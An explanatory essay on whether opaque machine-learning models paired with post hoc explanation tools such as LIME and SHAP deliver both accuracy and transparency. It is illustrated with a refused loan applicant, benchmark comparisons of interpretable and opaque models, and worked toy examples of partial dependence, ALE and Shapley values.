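# Opaque AI models with explanation tools: do they deliver both efficiency and transparency?

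## What the combined approach promises

Many AI systems combine a model chosen because it predicts well, but whose calculations nobody can follow, with a separate tool that explains its outputs afterwards. Supporters expect this combination to deliver both efficiency and transparency, so that no one has to give up accuracy to understand a prediction. Consumer lending is a convenient example because the law already requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions.

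### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on the repayment records of past customers. The model consists of several hundred decision trees, each of which sorts applicants by a few questions about income, debts and credit history. It combines their results into a score from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 55 or more. One applicant scores 38. A second program tests the model to identify which items lowered her score, and the bank sends her a letter listing the two that lowered it most: too much debt for her income and too short a credit history.

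Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to send applicants they turn down a letter stating the principal reasons. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's template, *Sample Form C-3* (2022), the lender tells the applicant that a scoring system gave points to the items in the application and that the total was too low.

The bank's model is an *opaque model*, or black box, which means that a person cannot follow its computation from input to output. Anyone can read one of its trees, but the model sums several hundred of them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts secret formulas as black boxes, though disclosing a complex formula would not make it simpler. The bank could have used an *inherently interpretable model*, whose designers constrain its form so that a person can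 follow how it reaches each output. An example is a ten-line scorecard that adds and subtracts points. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) notes that the scoring company FICO has trained its credit models with logistic regression, a method built on a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics, and gave interpretability as a reason.

The reasons in the letter are a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The tools that produce these explanations for a model in use are its *explanation layer*.

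A letter can be good or bad in three ways that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A letter that blames the applicant's debts is faithful only if they really lowered her score. *Completeness* is the share of the model's behaviour that the explanation accounts for. Two reasons may cover most of the decision about this applicant without showing how the model would treat the next one. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Too much debt" would sound right to nearly anyone, even if the model had ignored her debts. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who believes a false account of how a model predicted that a defendant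 would reoffend.

### Two kinds of efficiency

"Efficiency" covers two separate claims. One is that an opaque model gives the bank more accurate scores from the same data and staff time. Rudin opposes the pairing but partly agrees, because interpretable models can take a lot of work. Constraints on a model's form make the mathematical search for a good one harder, and someone who knows the field has to decide which form people there can read. But Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

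The other claim concerns computing efficiency, but an explanation layer can only add computation. LIME, one of the best-known tools, feeds the model thousands of altered copies of an input and measures how the output changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reported that with 5,000 copies a laptop needed under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, and that explaining one prediction of an image-recognition network took around ten minutes. Hardware has improved since, but the method still requires thousands of model runs to explain one prediction. A bank that sends its decisions by post can accept that delay, but a company that approves card payments in a fraction of a second may not be able to.

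### Five conditions

The promise comes down to five conditions. It holds for a given system only if all of them do.

1. **The opaque model performs better** than the best interpretable model that someone could reasonably build for the same task.
2. **The explanation is faithful** to what the opaque model computes.
3. **The explanation is complete enough for its purpose.** A refused applicant needs a few reasons. A bank examiner looking for discrimination needs to know how the model treats whole groups.
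4. **The explanation is cheap enough** that its cost in computing and staff time does not eat up the gain in performance.
5. **Its readers can use it** to do something better than they could without it.

Success on one condition is poor evidence for another. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because the odd highlights would make them distrust the model's wrong answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its output. Users also differ widely in how large an explanation they can use. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently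 worked through 29,050 rules.

### From a supposed trade-off to a tool

The belief that accuracy and interpretability conflict is older than explanation tools. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) listed "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy", which he labelled "Occam", among three lessons of machine learning. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later included a chart of the trade-off in the announcement of its Explainable AI programme. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives a testable version of the claim, in which the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models for a task is interpretable. This has to be checked for each task, and Rudin holds that for tables of meaningful data, an accurate and interpretable model often exists.

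If the trade-off is real, a tool that can explain any model from the outside seems to avoid it. In their paper on model-agnostic interpretability, Ribeiro and colleagues argued that once the explanation no longer depends on the model's form, the model can be "as flexible as necessary for the task", and an organisation can later swap in a better one while its users go on reading the same kind of explanation. Ribeiro and Singh (2016) wrote in *Nothing Else Matters* that such explanations "avoid the need to trade off accuracy". LIME came out the same year, and SHAP followed in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Both give each input feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues cautioned, however, that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands exact explanations.

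Lipton defines transparency as an understanding of how a model works, and finds it at three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from the input in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a single solution. Lipton treats post hoc explanations as a separate category because they convey something useful about a model, in words, pictures or similar cases, often without showing how it works.

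By this standard, the bank's letter does not make the model transparent. It supplies information about a model that stays opaque, which may be all the applicant wants but is less than the slogan suggests. Lipton does not treat simple models as automatically transparent either, because no one can simulate a linear model with thousands of features. People's explanations of their own decisions also appear to be post hoc.

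### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that the pairing can work for high-stakes decisions. The argument starts from what most of the field means by an explanation, which is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. Here, *f* is the bank's model and *g* is the explanation.

If *g* were completely faithful, it would compute exactly what *f* computes for every applicant. People can read *g*, or it would not be an explanation, so the bank would have an interpretable model and could score applicants with it instead of *f*. If the bank does need *f*, because no readable model does the same job, then *g* must differ from *f* for at least some applicants.

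If the explanation model *g* agrees with the opaque model *f* for 90% of applicants, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin concludes that she cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the opaque model either.

Even when the two models agree on every output, they may use different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Because both features correlate with race, a readable imitation could use race to make nearly the same predictions, and report that a man "is predicted to be arrested because he is black". Similarly, a tool could attribute the loan applicant's score to her postcode when the model computed it from her debts. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions".

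Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) names this multiplicity as a frequent cause of misleading explanations. Multiplicity arguably supports Rudin's argument in two ways, because it can make explanations misleading and because a task that allows more good models is more likely to have a readable one.

Before Rudin wrote, the inventors of the tools had conceded that their explanations were imperfect, so the disagreement is over how much damage the imperfection does. Ribeiro and colleagues said in the LIME paper that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the case in question. Lundberg and Lee wrote that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex one needs an "interpretable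 approximation".

### Leaving out and getting wrong

Defenders of post hoc explanation can answer that an explanation may be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin's *g* produces a score for every applicant, so it is bound to differ from *f* for some of them. The bank's letter only states that debt and a short history lowered one applicant's score more than anything else did, which can be true even though the letter leaves out hundreds of trees.

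The combined approach fits US credit law, which requires explanations to be faithful but does not require them to be complete. The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant ("length of residence" is enough), and the bureau doubts that giving more than four reasons would help.

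Jacovi and Goldberg agree that every explanation loses information and will differ from the model somewhere, so they reject treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. They argue that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, and ask whether that is enough. They would apply the same tests to inherently interpretable models, because a designer's claim that a model is interpretable doesn't prove that people are reading it correctly.

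*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly argues that approximations can give scientific understanding if their users acknowledge the limits and test the results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on them anyway. This comparison with experts helps the bank little, because the bank has a legal duty to report the factors it actually used.

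The reply answers the claim that every useful explanation contains a falsehood, but it does not address the letter that blames the postcode. To deal with that case, its defenders have to show that the stated reasons are true of the model, which means someone must check them against it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must be able to validate the accuracy of post hoc explanations, and that this might be impossible with less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the NCLC's entry on it in its library of consumer law, but Regulation B's requirement of accurate reasons does not depend on the circular.

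Good average faithfulness is not enough either, because explanations can still be wrong in the tenth of cases Rudin describes. Readers need some indication of how far to trust each explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating and displaying the faithfulness of each LIME explanation. Oh cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. However, such results usually describe the worst case. Rudin makes the same observation about the search for optimal interpretable models, which is also intractable in theory but sometimes takes under a minute in practice.

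Even a letter that faithfully explains an applicant's credit score describes only how the model works. The fact that debt lowered her score does not establish that debt makes people default. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a reliable model with a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about a phenomenon, but that claims about the phenomenon's structure need outside evidence.

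Finally, the omissions must not mislead the reader about what to do. Hatherley and colleagues concede this difficulty in a footnote about a manager who rejects a proposal, citing lack of budget, but is really worried about their own job. Lack of budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change the manager's decision.

True reasons can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 24 points when high debt and a short credit history occur together, but nothing when only one is present. The applicant has both, so she scores 38 instead of 62. A tool that splits the loss evenly reports minus 12 for each. Both factors did count, and the numbers add up exactly to her score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*. But she would conclude that paying off her debts would raise her score only to 50, still short of the 55 she needs,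 and might not bother. Paying them off would actually raise it to 62, and she would get the loan.

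## How much accuracy an opaque model gains

Whether the bank needs an opaque model depends on how well a readable one would do on the same data. For consumer credit, researchers have measured almost no difference in accuracy between the two. The difference is larger for some other tabular data, and for images and language no simple model comes close to the accuracy of an opaque one.

### Measuring the gap

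The usual measure is *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike accuracy, the share of customers a model classifies correctly, AUC doesn't depend on where the bank sets its cut-off.

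A fair comparison needs a strong model on each side. Rudin questions comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. Analysts also have to tune both models by trying many settings and keeping the ones that work best on data set aside for tuning. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. On one dataset, about customers who might leave a company, tuning alone raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.777 to 0.816.

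The final score has to come from cases that were not used in training or tuning. Analysts should also repeat the test on several random splits of the data, because a single split can favour either model by chance.

Even then, a small test can miss a real difference, so failing to find one does not prove that there is none. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) therefore decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 0.005 AUC. They trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. Their interpretable model would pass only if the results ruled out a loss larger than this margin, and it passed in comparisons with all nine other models. Its AUC averaged 0.8430 over five random splits, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost,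 a popular method that combines many decision trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a *tabular foundation model*. Such models are large networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new table without further training.

The choice of survey questions mattered much more than the choice of model. Two of the questions were about things that usually follow a heart problem, such as an earlier diagnosis of coronary disease. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

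### Readable models for tables

The ten-line scorecard the bank could have used is a *scoring system*. People have written such systems by hand for about a century, but an algorithm can now choose the items and the points. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five items, each worth one point for or against.

Rule lists and small decision trees sort cases by a few yes-or-no questions. Older algorithms add whichever question helps most at each step, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Newer ones search for the model *f* that minimises

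(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*),

where size is the number of rules or branches and λ is the price of each. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. An algorithm of this kind, CORELS, produced three rules based on age, sex and past offences. They predicted rearrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this tie is weak evidence about what an opaque machine learning model could do.

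*Additive models* replace the fixed points with curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write the model as

*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ),

where each *g* is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature. In a credit model, for instance, the curve for debt might rise steeply until debts reach half of income and then flatten out. A reader can look up each contribution on its curve and add them up.

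The interpretable model in the heart-attack study was an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and can include extra terms for selected pairs of features. For the refused applicant, a pair term could subtract 24 points for high debt and a short history together but nothing for either alone, which single-feature curves cannot do. The bank could read that term directly from the model. Pair terms cannot capture interactions among three or more features.

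No single type of readable model is always best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. No method consistently led at predicting yes-or-no outcomes. A bank that tries only one readable model may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by giving up its opaque one. Trying several takes time, and the methods that force a model to be small were slower to train.

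### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, suggests that readers may find it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Rudin explains this with the *Rashomon set*, which is all models with an error within a small amount ε of the best model's error. If the best model misclassifies 27% of loan applicants and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 28%.

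For loans, this set is probably large. Whether someone repays depends partly on later events, such as an illness or a lost job, that no model can predict from the application form. Many different models therefore have about the same error, which makes it more likely that one of them is readable. The *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all the models considered that belong to the set, lets analysts estimate that likelihood before they start searching.

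The argument fails where only a few models are accurate. If the inputs determine the outcome almost exactly, but through complicated combinations, only models that capture those combinations come close to the best model's accuracy. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that even a large set of accurate models may contain no simple one, and that Rudin has not shown that such sets are usually large. They also point out that a decision tree can grow too large for anyone to read, and that knowing a good simple model exists is different from finding it.

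### The FICO case

The best-known test of the idea used the records of about 10,000 loan applicants from a competition run by FICO. Each record had 23 items, such as the number of late payments and the share of available credit in use. Rudin's team entered a two-layer additive model. The first layer turns the items into ten subscores, and the second combines those into a final score.

Rudin reports the results in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, a set of slides. The additive model had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806. Among the opaque models, boosted decision trees had the highest accuracy, 73%, and a neural network had the highest AUC, 0.80. An even simpler entry from IBM, which asked six questions, won first prize. Its accuracy was 71.8%, but its AUC was only 0.62, so it was much worse at ranking applicants by risk.

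The slides give no margin of error. Even if all 10,000 applicants had served as test cases, an accuracy near 73% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a lead of 0.8 points suggests a tie more than a win. Erickson and colleagues later tested the same kind of home-equity credit data with repeated splits and careful tuning, and also found a tie, with an AUC of 0.799 for an EBM and 0.798 for CatBoost.

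### Other tables

The table below gives AUCs from Erickson and colleagues' benchmark for six yes-or-no predictions. They tuned every model except TabICL, which they ran as published.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Serious trouble repaying debts | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
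| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| Satisfaction of airline customers | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Whether a driver will use a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.846 |

On the three consumer-credit tasks, the EBM comes within 0.005 of the best opaque model in the table. A bank that switched from the EBM to TabICL would correctly rank at most five more pairs of customers out of every thousand. Logistic regression is behind the best opaque model by 0.014 to 0.043, so the bank's choice among interpretable models matters more here than whether the model is interpretable.

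The gap is wider on the coupon data, where CatBoost beats the EBM by 0.036, or 36 more correct pairs in every thousand. It can be wider still when the models predict a quantity. The EBM's typical error was 47% larger than CatBoost's for the noise that an aircraft wing section makes in a wind tunnel, and 25% larger for a measure of protein structure. These physical measurements probably involve less chance than loan repayments do, so a flexible model has more to capture.

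Across all 51 datasets, the benchmark's ratings imply that a tuned CatBoost model should beat a tuned EBM about four times out of five. Many of those wins are narrow. Erickson and colleagues found that the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average, 8% lower than CatBoost's, 15% lower than the EBM's and 31% lower than a linear model's.

Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers from many fields that tested additive models and neural networks on 430 datasets, and similarly found no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better when the data had more rows and features, although their advantage shrank over the years. Many of the papers left out details of the data or the networks, which makes this pattern less certain. Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against a trade-off,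 but note that the study covered a narrow selection of datasets.

Any gain in accuracy can also require more computing. In the heart-attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor and had an AUC 0.001 higher.

### The dispute over the trade-off

*Improving Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers still disagree about whether accuracy and interpretability conflict. Part of the disagreement comes from Rudin having made both a weaker and a stronger claim. In the 2018 paper, Rudin denies only that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, and the FICO result and the credit benchmarks support this. Rudin goes further in the slides, stating that for tabular data "most machine learning methods are equally accurate, including sparse models". The coupon and wind-tunnel results contradict this stronger claim.

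Rudin objects that benchmarks keep the data fixed, whereas in real projects, analysts who can read their model notice mistakes in the data, correct them and build better features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out this kind of work and that it could change the ranking. Better features might close the gap on the coupon data, but someone would have to build and test them.

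Crook and colleagues object that this work takes time and expertise, and that a fair comparison would give the same resources to a team that builds an opaque model and then studies how it works. They propose a three-way trade-off between explainability, performance and time. For some tasks, a team with a fixed amount of time must give up some explainability to improve performance, while a team with more time may be able to improve both. This fits the evidence better than the view that explainability always reduces performance or the view that it never does. Crook and colleagues agree with Rudin that high-stakes decisions justify the extra effort.

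People also disagree about how large a loss is acceptable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks in drug research. On average, the main transparent model came within 5% of the best opaque model's accuracy and within 0.1 of its AUC, which the 2025 paper calls a modest disparity. But a model whose AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 would lose a third of its advantage over guessing.

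Most of these studies assume that small trees are readable and boosted trees are not. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested that assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two real public-policy problems. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well people felt they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and opaque models could be as explainable to people as interpretable ones. One possible reason is that more information about a model confused its users. The result does not make the opaque models transparent, because someone can anticipate a model's output without being able to follow its calculation. But a bank that accepts a less accurate model because it is readable should check that its staff can read it.

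### Images and language

In images and text, nearly all the useful information is in combinations of many inputs, which simple models leave out. Each column of a loan table means something to a lender, but a single pixel of a photograph means nothing by itself. A dog can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any light, so giving points for the brightness of a particular pixel wouldn't help a scorecard find it. In text, "not" can reverse the meaning of the words after it, and "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river.

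For years, researchers designed features by hand, such as detectors for particular shapes. Crook and colleagues point out that these never performed well enough on images or language, and that deep networks overtook them by learning their own features from data. Almost anyone can recognise a dog, but nobody has written down how to do it in terms of pixels. Even if people could describe some of the features, there might be too many to write by hand. Crook and colleagues think that language models improved as they grew because larger models could learn dependencies between words that are too subtle to state simply.

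Today, an opaque network clearly performs better than any scorecard, small tree or additive model of the raw input, although the failure of simple models over several decades does not prove that a good one is impossible. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. One example in the slides is a network for mammograms that describes the edges of a lump before it predicts whether the lump is cancerous. Developers have also built language models with partly interpretable designs. Such networks are the realistic alternative to fully opaque ones.

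## Explaining a prediction by its input features

After choosing an opaque model, the bank still has to tell refused applicants which details lowered their scores. The most common tools describe the model through its input features. Partial dependence draws a curve for each feature, showing how the model's average output changes with that feature. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, with numbers called *feature attributions*. In their general form, all three run the model on altered inputs and record its outputs, so they work on any model.

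### A model small enough to check

The following model has two features, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂

The last term is an *interaction*, which makes the effect of each feature depend on the value of the other. The model outputs 4 when both features are +1, 0 when both are −1, and −2 when they differ. Its average output is 0, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 6. Each feature contributes 1 to the variance on its own, and the interaction contributes the other 4.

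### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence as a way to interpret models made of many small trees. It needs the trained model and a table of *n* customers, usually the training data. To find the curve for debt, an analyst sets every customer's debts to the same value *v*, leaves their other details alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs:

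PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, other features of customer *i*)

Repeating this for *K* values of *v* gives *K* points on the curve.

In the small model, fixing *x*₁ at +1 gives outputs of 4 and −2 equally often, which average 1. Fixing it at −1 gives −2 and 0 equally often, which average −1. The curve for *x*₁ is therefore *x*₁, and the curve for *x*₂ is *x*₂. The interaction disappears because, for either value of *x*₁, it adds 2 half the time and subtracts 2 the other half.

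Adding the two curves' values at (1, −1) gives 0, but the model outputs −2. Over all four combinations, the curves reproduce 2 of the 6 units of variance in the model's output, so their *R²*, the share of variance they reproduce, is 1/3. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect copy, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. Friedman warned that a set of such plots can seldom depict a whole model, though it can give useful clues.

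Partial dependence has a different problem when features are correlated. If the bank sets everyone's income to $20,000, some of its customers will have that income and a million-dollar mortgage. The training data probably included no one like this, so the model's output may be meaningless, but it still enters the average. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrates this problem with two features that were nearly equal in every training case. A decision tree had learned the relationship well, but its partial dependence curves were badly wrong because they relied on predictions for combinations that never occurred.

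Apley's alternative is *accumulated local effects* (ALE). It divides the feature's range into narrow intervals and moves each customer only between the two ends of the interval they are already in:

ALE(*v*) = Σ over intervals up to *v* of the average change in *f* between the lower and upper end

A constant centres the finished curve on zero. The average in each interval covers only the customers in it, so a customer with an income of $52,000 might be tried at $50,000 and $55,000 but never at $20,000. This avoids most unrealistic combinations but doesn't solve the problem of interactions. When a model multiplies two positively correlated features, the partial dependence curves can be flat while the ALE curves are U-shaped. Apley finds it unclear which set of curves is more meaningful and advises against reading single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong.

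For each feature, a partial dependence curve with *K* points takes *K* × *n* model evaluations on data from *n* customers, while an ALE curve takes 2*n*, however many intervals it has. With 10,000 customers and 50 points, that is 500,000 evaluations against 20,000. The bank runs these evaluations once for each version of its model, not once for each applicant. For tree models, Friedman also gave a shortcut that computes partial dependence from the trees without passing through the data.

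### LIME

LIME starts from one applicant. It makes *N* altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble her. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as choosing the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The output is a slope for each feature that *g* uses. Multiplying a slope by the difference between the applicant's value and the average turns it into a contribution. The cost is *N* model evaluations for each explanation, which was 5,000 in the timings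 by Ribeiro and colleagues.

LIME's explanation depends on σ. Suppose it explains the small model at (1, −1), using all four combinations as copies. If σ is so large that the copies all count equally, the slopes are 1 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂, the same as in the partial dependence curves. As σ shrinks, the slopes approach −1 and 3, which are the model's slopes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. At an intermediate σ, where each changed feature cuts a copy's weight to a third, the slopes are 0 and 2. The analyst's choice of σ therefore determines whether *x*₁ appears to raise the output, lower it or have no effect.

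Each of the three answers accurately summarises some neighbourhood, but an applicant who receives only one cannot tell which neighbourhood it describes. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore treats a local surrogate's faithfulness as dependent on the region tested and the alterations used to fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues also recognised that a weighted sum may not be faithful even close to the applicant if the model is highly non-linear there. The choice of features can also rule out a good explanation. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of important patches will not reveal this, because the colour is everywhere in the picture.

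### SHAP

SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one moves the average. Because the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. The attribution for feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

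*M* is the number of features and *S* is a set of features already revealed. *v*(*S*) is the average output when those features have the applicant's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

The small model's two features can be revealed in only two orders. At (1, −1), revealing *x*₁ first moves the average from 0 to 1, a change of +1, and revealing *x*₂ then moves it to −2, a change of −3. In the other order, *x*₂ moves it from 0 to −1 and *x*₁ then moves it to −2, so each changes it by −1. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives 0 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂.

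| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Model output | Sum of the partial dependence curves | SHAP for *x*₁ | SHAP for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the curves, the SHAP values add up to the model's output in every row, but they still don't show the interaction. At (1, −1), changing *x*₁ to −1 would raise the output from −2 to 0. Yet the SHAP values there are 0 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂, so a reader would naturally conclude that *x*₁ doesn't matter. The model 2*x*₂, which ignores *x*₁, has the same SHAP values at this point.

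Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. Local accuracy makes the values add up. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution never falls, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's attribution doesn't fall either. The third property only requires absent features to receive zero. These properties constrain how SHAP divides the credit, but they don't guarantee that a reader will draw the right conclusion from the values. Adding up is a particularly weak test, since attributions of 5 and −7 would also add up to −2.

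The exact calculation needs *v*(*S*) for every set of features. The 23 items in the FICO competition form 2²³, or about 8.4 million, sets. If the bank averaged over 100 other customers for each set, it would need more than 800 million model evaluations to explain one refusal. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* approximates the values from a sample of sets, using a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

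Much faster methods exist for models made of trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, computed exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees instead of running the model on millions of altered inputs. They estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease predictions, which covered 10,745 patient visits and 333 features. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, have since made the calculation up to 10.6 times faster on ordinary processors, and their code has replaced the older method in XGBoost, a widely used library for such models. A bank whose opaque model consists of trees can therefore explain every decision with little computation. However, the fast version relies on a shortcut for the unrevealed features, which Wettenstein and colleagues note can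 give different values for two trees that compute the same thing.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model these explanations convey. They reason that an accurate account of how a model treats its inputs should be enough to predict the model's output. They compare their method to asking people to predict a model's output from its explanations, except that a fixed formula makes the predictions.

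For partial dependence and ALE, the formula adds up the values of the curves at the new customer's feature values. SHAP and LIME produce separate numbers for each customer, so Selbæk and Hammer first turned these into curves of attribution against feature value. For each feature, they divided the customers into 20 groups by value and averaged the attributions within each group. They set the overall level to match the model's average output but fitted nothing else. A flexible learning algorithm might have scored higher, but it could have learned things that the explanation did not contain.

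They applied the test to 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They split each dataset 20 times, each time computing the explanations on three quarters of the data and testing the rebuilt predictors on the rest.

| Explanation | R² against the model | R² with refitted weights | R² after shuffling | AUC on the outcome |
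|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

SHAP conveyed about 80% of the variance in the models' outputs, the most of any method, and beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. The small difference between ALE and partial dependence could easily be due to chance. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that ALE benefits from how it handles correlated features but does worse when features interact, and that the two effects roughly cancel.

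LIME scores low partly because its fitting procedure shrinks the slopes towards zero, which makes the curves too flat. When Selbæk and Hammer used a regression to rescale each curve, LIME's R² rose from 0.540 to 0.762. Someone who looks only at the order of LIME's reasons is misled less than someone who relies on their sizes.

They also checked that the scores came from the explanations. When they shuffled each curve's heights across feature values, every method scored below zero. They then applied the same grouping and averaging to the model's raw outputs, without using attributions. Even with refitted weights, this scored only 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence.

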